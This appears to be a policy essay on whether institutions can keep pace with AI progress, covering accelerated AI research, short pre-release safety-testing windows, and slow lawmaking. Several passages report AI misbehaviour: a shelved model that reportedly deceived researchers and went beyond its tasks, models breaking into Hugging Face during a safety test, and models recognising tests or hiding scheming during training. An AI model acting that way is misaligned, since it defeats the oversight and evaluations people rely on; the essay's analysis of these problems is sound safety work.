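The argument also depends on extra labour having produced the extra progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to produce gains, so that part did not require researchers to work faster. And if the employee who credited hiring was right, the human workforce has been growing faster than it used to.

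Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The same month, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of the company's staff because of its small sample and question framing.

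Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this increase implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

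In April, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. METR's later finding makes a fourfold speedup more plausible than it looked then. A tenfold speedup depends much more on Cotra's assumptions.

### Research that agents still can't do alone

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This implies a transition time (T) of 12 months.

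Coding is only one part of AI research. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all produce nothing useful. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of this. AI can still double the pace by doing the engineering for people who choose the questions and judge the answers.

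These limits are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of labour. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as fast. For the researcher to be ten times as fast, the part AI can't speed up must be no more than 10% of the original job. Researchers can loosen this limit by changing how they work, for instance by testing twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which two to test. The employee who described trying far more ideas may be doing this already. But each experiment uses compute, so this works only while there are enough chips.

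### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An institution could plan around a pace that had doubled once and then held steady. It would be much harder to plan for a loop in which better AI keeps speeding up the next round of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no more people or compute. In their basic model, this happens when

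s + a × r > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, counting only the effect of past discoveries on later ones. A 1% rise in efficiency also makes AI a% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability increases the flow of improvements by r%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, so steady growth there has required ever more research effort. If s were 0.4 in AI, the effect through better models, a × r, would have to exceed 0.6 for growth to accelerate.

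Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and a 15% gain to a fourfold increase. On these rough figures, acceleration was not self-sustaining in September, when the paper came out, but the gain per point had been rising.

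METR's assessment came two months later. Davidson took it as evidence that better models add much more research labour than expected, which strengthens one part of the loop. It also counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research at all, since progress doubled anyway. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could set in later and that runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

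The economists add that a feedback loop might improve only the narrow skills useful for AI research and affect the rest of the economy much less. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is more useful to an institution worried about automated hacking than to one worried about AI running a business.

### Response time when progress speeds up

When research speeds up, AI capabilities change more during a given response time (R). If algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, a year of software progress at the old pace takes six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one. Overall progress speeds up less if training compute still grows fivefold a year. Effective compute then grows 45-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and a year of overall progress at the old pace takes about eight and a half months.

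The table applies METR's range of estimates to an institution that needs 24 months to respond. The last column shows how quickly the institution would have to respond so that AI progresses no more in the meantime than it did before.

| Pace compared with before | Progress during a 24-month response, in months at the old pace | Response time that would offset the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 26 | 22 months |
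| 1.4 times | 34 | 17 months |
| 1.9 times | 46 | 13 months |
| 2.9 times | 70 | 8 months |

At the low end of the estimates, a regulator could keep up by holding fewer meetings, but at the central estimate it would have to do everything in about half the time, which may more than double its costs.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that strong self-improvement could change society on a scale comparable to the Enlightenment. People had generations to adjust to the Enlightenment. Adjusting to that much change within a few years would cost more, because institutions would have to replace safety tests, training courses, security equipment and detailed rules before getting much use from them. Suppose a safety test takes six months to build, and models outgrow it 24 months after work on it begins, so testers can use it for 18 months. If progress doubles in speed, models outgrow the test after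 12 months and testers can use it for only six, which triples the cost of each month of testing. A faster institution also needs more experts at once, and the experienced people who could train them are already busy.

The economists think politics and regulation could slow AI deployment considerably, even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration hold. Slower deployment would give institutions more time to deal with harms from wide use, but it would help less with models that a company uses only internally.

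### Models that outsiders can't see

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They predicted that AI companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might never release some of them. Their reasoning was mainly economic. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable staff, so a company gains a great deal by automating their work first. Keeping the model private also denies competitors the same advantage.

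Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's chart of code per engineer marks the two dates separately. In April 2026, while the model was still unreleased, it made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Opus 4 had achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025. METR dated unreleased models by the day when most employees gained access, which let it place them on the same timeline as public ones.

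The gap between internal and public models is sometimes small. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models in METR's data have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The unreleased model of November 2026 is a more serious case for a regulator because it is well ahead of Fable 5.2.

A company's public statements can also lag behind what it knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered this more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

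METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given an outside evaluator unusual access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm. But at 1.9 times the old pace, AI progress during the delay would equal about seven months of progress at the old pace.

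Any delay in disclosure shortens outsiders' warning time by the same amount. If a capability becomes dangerous six months after staff see the first reliable sign, and the public hears of that sign four months after staff do, the public has two months of warning. If the speed of progress doubles but disclosure still takes four months, the capability becomes dangerous after three months, one month before the public hears of the sign.

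## How long safety testing takes and how long it is given

If a developer lets outsiders test a new model before release, they can discover a dangerous capability while the company can still hold the model back. This pre-deployment evaluation is part of response time (R). A thorough evaluation takes weeks if the tests already exist, and much longer if testers have to build them first. Developers have usually given outside testers between a few days and three weeks.

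### What a serious evaluation involves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers do much of their work before they receive a model. They work out how an AI could contribute to a particular harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and write tasks that measure the abilities it would need. They also collect results from people or older models for comparison. If an AI will mark the answers, experts write the marking rules and check the AI's marks against their own.

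Preparing a test can take most of a year, as it did for the GPT-4 biology trials, and METR needed six months to add longer tasks to its time-horizon test. Timing people also gets slower as models improve, because the tasks get longer. If three experts each attempt ten tasks, and each task takes a working week, they will need ten weeks.

Once testers have the model, they try to draw out its best performance, a step known as elicitation. They vary the instructions, give the model software tools, train it further and look for ways around its safeguards. They develop these methods on separate tasks, because tuning the model to the test itself would overstate its abilities. They then run the tests, check the results and report to the developer.

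AISI divides this work into three levels.

| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A surprising or worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next. If "several weeks" means three or four, testing a model at all three levels takes about five or six weeks. The most worrying models therefore take longest to test, and testers may not know at the start that they will need extra time.

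### The time developers allow

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing windows that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked its work, but most entries quote the tester's report or the system card, a developer's published account of a model and its tests. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

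| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
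| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI, AISI's US counterpart | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

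Only o3 and GPT-5 got more than half of the recommended 20 business days. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, the longest access miclchen found among recent models. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, about enough time for its light automated tests but not for the checks and report that normally follow.

Testing time has shrunk for some testers but not all. AISI's time with new Claude models fell from about a week in late 2025 to three working days in February 2026, while METR had longer with Mythos 5.1 than it had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in 2023, which suggests a slower process, but it did not disclose how long they had the model. Developers publish testing times for only some models, so these figures can't establish an industry-wide trend.

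In July 2026, some testers told reporters that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model, which has a usage limit, so they can use up their access before the testing period ends.

A usage limit matters most when testers are looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run takes half an hour, that takes about six days with ten runs at a time, or about a month if the limit allows only two.

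In September 2026, AISI got no early access to several models. One was reportedly Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that US organisations did get access to it. AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had since paused some external cybersecurity tests after failures in security controls and model behaviour.

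Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If two governments test one after the other, the second gets its results later, and if the release date doesn't move, it may have no time to test beforehand.

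### Why windows stay short

Developers have practical reasons to limit access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a longer evaluation takes more staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that testers assess a different version from the one the public gets. Security is another concern because a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, found that developers restrict access for this reason, which leaves evaluators without information they need.

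Most outside testing is also voluntary. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because they have to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that insists on four weeks of testing may get no access to the next model.

The number of models adds to the time pressure on testers. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models in two years, which averages one every three and a half weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within about three weeks. If each had received 20 business days of testing before release, all five evaluations would have been under way at once. Testing bodies would need several teams, each with people who know how to test for biological weapons or hacking.

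### What testers can't do in a week

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability, or occasionally report one that the model doesn't have.

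Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Running existing tests faster would not have helped, because the right tests did not exist. Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was more informative than a hurried pass would have been, but it did not delay the release.

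METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows what a well-prepared tester can do in two weeks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments.

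Before the release, METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But this conclusion depended heavily on figures from Anthropic, the model's developer, and Anthropic notes in its system card that METR did not set out to verify compliance with any specific safety threshold.

Better preparation and deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. AISI designs its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts its reports before it receives a model, so it can start testing immediately. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers see the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, which can produce precise results from fewer runs. Neither helps much if a model has an ability nobody prepared for.

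### Tests that wear out

Tests prepared in advance are also useful only for a limited time. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to the maximum or pass the level it was meant to detect. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, described automated tests of AI research skills. By the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, and Anthropic no longer ran them. Public results for ARC-AGI-3 show that models went from solving almost none of it to solving most of it in eight months.

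A test can be outdated soon after it is finished. Suppose a benchmark's hardest tasks take people eight times as long as its easiest, and models can just do the easiest ones when work on it begins. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, they reach the hardest tasks in about 11 months. A team that spends six months building the benchmark can use it for only five. To get the full 11 months of use, the team would have to make the easiest tasks about three times as long as those models can do when work begins, and find experts with time to attempt them.

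Harder tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that he was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. The new version would require serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a test. If a software company fixed and published one of the flaws, that flaw could become much less useful for testing because later models might learn about it in training.

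A saturated test can leave a developer unsure what to do with a worrying score. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people rather than real ones. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but they also mean Anthropic released the model without a reliable measure of this ability.

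As tests become less useful, companies rely more on their own experience with the models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly because staff had used the model extensively and found it wasn't close to doing so. Anthropic also has a newer internal test, in which a model is given the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

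This test should be fairly easy to update, because engineers keep solving new problems, but outsiders can't run it without access to the company's records. Experience with a model also takes time to build up. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about Mythos 5.1's behaviour was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5's, because staff had used the newer model less.

### When models recognise a test

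Test results take longer to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently after release. After a good result, testers have to find out whether the model would behave the same way if it thought the situation was real. They can build more realistic scenarios or examine the model's internal workings, but both take time, and the second requires deeper access than most outsiders have.

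*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had affected a choice the model made in 43% of its behavioural test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

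### When testing stops a release

Testing can prevent a release even when developers are moving quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the new model because of safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up a substantial product. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

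Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, when it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

In both cases the company knew about the problem before a general release and could act on it. An outside tester would have had to persuade the company first. But because these are cases in which a company noticed a problem and chose to act, they don't show how often a one-week evaluation misses something, or what a company would do if only an outside tester were worried.

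### Testing during training

Testing a finished model delays its release, so the developer loses a day of sales for each extra day of testing. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine a model while the developer is still training it. Because this work would run alongside training, Apollo does not expect it to delay releases.

Apollo mainly wants to detect scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a model could show signs of this partway through training and learn to hide them by the end. Evaluators would begin by testing intermediate versions of the model. With more access, they would also inspect the training data and review a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that repeatedly trains a model to stop producing alarming reasoning, for example,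 may only teach it to conceal its reasoning.

Earlier testing would lengthen warning time (W). If the later stages of training take three months and a worrying sign appears after one, an evaluator who sees it then has two months longer to respond than one who receives only the finished model. That is enough time to build a missing test, or at least to start one. AISI has considered a simpler version, in which testers do most of their work on an earlier model similar enough to the one the company will release. Nobody has yet established how similar it would have to be.

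Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but it is very uncertain about this. Developers would have to share some of their most valuable secrets with outsiders who have not yet shown that the method works, and those outsiders can't develop it without access. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. Developers could test the idea at lower risk by starting with old training runs or small samples of data, as Apollo suggests.

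The case for testing earlier grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, responded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could examine the models, the company's monitoring and its use of unreleased models.

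On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

Another proposal, from annawang (2026) in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would require a company to test each substantially more capable model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start when the company registered a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and the company could continue training in the meantime. The period would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. Ten days would be enough for AISI's light tests with checks and a report, or for its standard tests, but probably not for both in turn. Ninety days would cover all three levels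 and leave about seven weeks to build a test nobody had planned for.

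## How long laws, rules and treaties take

A company can choose to test every new model for 90 days before using it. Requiring all companies to do so takes a law, which legislators usually need years to pass and put into effect. By then, developers may be several generations past the models that prompted it.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers call this mismatch the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011 as a growing gap between the pace of technology and the slower response of legal and ethical oversight, according to Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, thought the gap was widening because AI was developing faster while legislation, rulemaking and court review were slowing down. Wallach and Marchant (2019), in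 *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, blamed cumbersome procedures and safeguards for the slow response, and predicted that rules tailored to a fast-moving technology would arrive after it had begun to affect people.

Legislating earlier is also difficult, because lawmakers would have to act before anyone fully knows a technology's effects. The technology is easiest to shape at that stage and harder to control once it is in wide use. This is the Collingridge dilemma, a close relative of the evidence dilemma, and Liu (2026) connects it with the pacing problem in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*.

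Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of their examples is the use of training compute to decide which models need stricter rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4. But developers can now improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer on each question. A model below the threshold may therefore be able to do things that legislators expected only from models above it.

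Reuel and Undheim (2024) warned in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that better training methods also weaken the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would take about 10²⁴ two years later. This weakness is fairly easy to repair, because the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold without a new law and designate risky models that fall below it. Agreeing on a better measure than compute would be harder.

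### The EU's AI Act, from GPT-3 to GPT-6

The AI Act's public record is unusually complete, so it shows which stages of lawmaking took longest. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended uses. It would have banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applications.

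Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the proposal for the EU's AI Act did not define general-purpose AI. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. ChatGPT had no single intended use, so it did not fit the proposal's categories. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a separate chapter for general-purpose models while negotiating the law.

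The table shows some of the leading models at each stage. Most of the dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Some leading models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | GPT-4 |
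| August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | o1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | o3, Grok 4 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps applies | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | – |
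| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | – |

EU negotiators took about 12 months after ChatGPT's launch to agree on rules for models like it. Developers' duties began 32 months after the launch, and the European Commission could fine them after 44 months. Most of the delay came after the political agreement, while the EU formally adopted the law and gave companies and regulators time to prepare.

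GPT-4 was the leading model when negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act. GPT-5, with a time horizon about 60 times as long, came out within a week of when developers' duties began. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act is broad enough to cover both models, but its new duties did not bind the developer of either during the 20 months between the agreement and the start of those duties.

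The rules for high-risk systems have taken even longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Without standards, a company that sells recruitment software knows it must manage risks but has no agreed way to show that it has.

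The EU therefore postponed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and by a year for systems inside products such as lifts and medical devices. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. There was also a political reason, as the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* presents the amendment as part of a campaign to reduce regulation and make Europe more competitive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly gave the EU more time.

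This amendment to the EU's AI Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the Act itself. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators were working to a deadline, because the old rules for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply on 2 August.

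Legislators used the same amendment to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, citing the spread of such systems since the original Act passed. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes one of Parliament's negotiators calling the ban a key part of its mandate. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026, and the ban began to apply in December. A legislature can evidently act within a year if a suitable bill is already moving and few people want to defend the practice. Legislators would probably take longer to agree on a rule that cost the largest AI companies a lot of money.

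### Rulemaking, courts and treaties

In the United States, Congress often passes a general law and leaves the details to a federal agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments, answers the main objections and issues a final version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 such rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 GAO found that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Over four years, the time horizon of AI models would grow more than a hundredfold even if it doubled only every seven months.

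Companies and states can then challenge the rule in court. An appeals court often takes about a year to decide, and a Supreme Court case can add another year or more. Judges can suspend the rule in the meantime, so even a rule adopted quickly may never take effect. In October 2023, for example, the Federal Communications Commission proposed rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It had already written similar rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017, and it adopted the new ones only six months after proposing them. A court suspended them in summer 2024 and struck them down in January 2025.

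The judges in that case relied on a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. An agency that applies an old law to AI now runs a greater risk of losing in court. Marchant and Wallach were already complaining of "endless litigation" in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology. A developer that expects to win, or only wants to postpone a rule, has good reason to sue.

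Treaties can take longer still. In 2013, governments decided to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. That year, a leading AI result was a program that learned to play Atari video games. The governments did not agree to start developing rules until November 2026. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If the experts finish on time, the talks will have taken 15 years to produce a draft. Governments would then need to ratify any binding treaty.

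These talks work by consensus, so a few reluctant countries can hold up all the others. Negotiators have sometimes avoided this. After governments in the same UN forum failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited the countries that wanted one to negotiate separately. They signed a treaty in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. An AI treaty without the United States and China would probably have much less effect, because developers in those two countries produced almost 89% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite.

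### Fast responses and what made them possible

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took less than a week to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. On 5 November, three of the company's robotaxis entered a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". The DMV issued the ban on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states too.

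The DMV could act this quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency added a restriction to Waymo's existing permit. It did not have to pass a rule or win a lawsuit first. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so a long investigation hurts the company more than the public.

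California took years to create its powers over self-driving cars. The legislature told the DMV to write rules in 2012, and the rules for cars without a human driver took effect in 2018. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in 2025, so the state had these powers before the dangers of that service arose.

The six-day figure leaves out an earlier failure on 18 May, when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the DMV's statement that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Counting from May, California took almost six months to keep the cars away from freeway construction workers. Response time (R) should run until a measure works, because an agency that acts quickly may have to act more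 than once.

Governments also responded to ChatGPT at very different speeds.

| Response | Time after ChatGPT's launch | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority orders a halt, March 2023 | 4 months | EU data protection law, in force since 2018 |
| China's rules for public generative AI services apply, August 2023 | 8–9 months | Existing internet and data laws |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | 11 months | Partly a defence production law from 1950 |
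| EU duties for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 32 months | New legislation |

The three faster governments used existing powers, so none of them had to pass a new law through a parliament. Italy's order was narrow but had an immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

The United States responded quickly by using an executive order, but this also made its response easy to reverse. President Biden's order led to a requirement that developers report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A president can cancel an order in a day, while the EU needed eight months to postpone part of its AI Act.

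In June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department used long-standing export control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. These cases show that the US government can interrupt the release of a frontier model without waiting for Congress. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Private settlements also make it hard for other developers to learn what they have to do to avoid the same treatment.

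US states have passed AI laws faster than Congress. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. But none of these laws requires a permit like Waymo's. Developers can generally release a new model in the United States without permission, so a regulator that discovers a danger has no permit to restrict and must use some other legal power.

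### Delay in seeing and delay in acting

Officials may respond slowly because they don't know about a problem, or because they know and don't act. Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, proposes measuring these two delays separately. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see a change and its effects. Institutional lag is the time from a verified sign of the change to a substantive response. Liu adds a third measure, distributive lag, which is the time from measurable harm to workers or regions until support reaches them.

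Liu's example of a change that is hard to see is a warehouse where robots take over carrying goods while people still pick and pack them. Official statistics show the same number of people in the same occupation, although their hours, tasks and pay may have changed. A labour ministry that waits for mass layoffs will start its response late, however quickly it then acts. Liu has little data on how widely such robots are used, partly because nobody collects it systematically.

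Within response time (R), observational lag covers detection and part of assessment, and institutional lag covers most of the rest. The cases differed in which lag was long. ChatGPT was visible to everyone within weeks, so nearly all of the EU's 32 months was institutional lag. California kept both lags short in November because the police saw one of the incidents themselves and the DMV already had the power to respond. The problem with Anthropic's progress in automating AI research was observational lag. The public learned almost four months late that the company's models might have crossed its early-warning threshold, so even a regulator that could act in a day would have been late.

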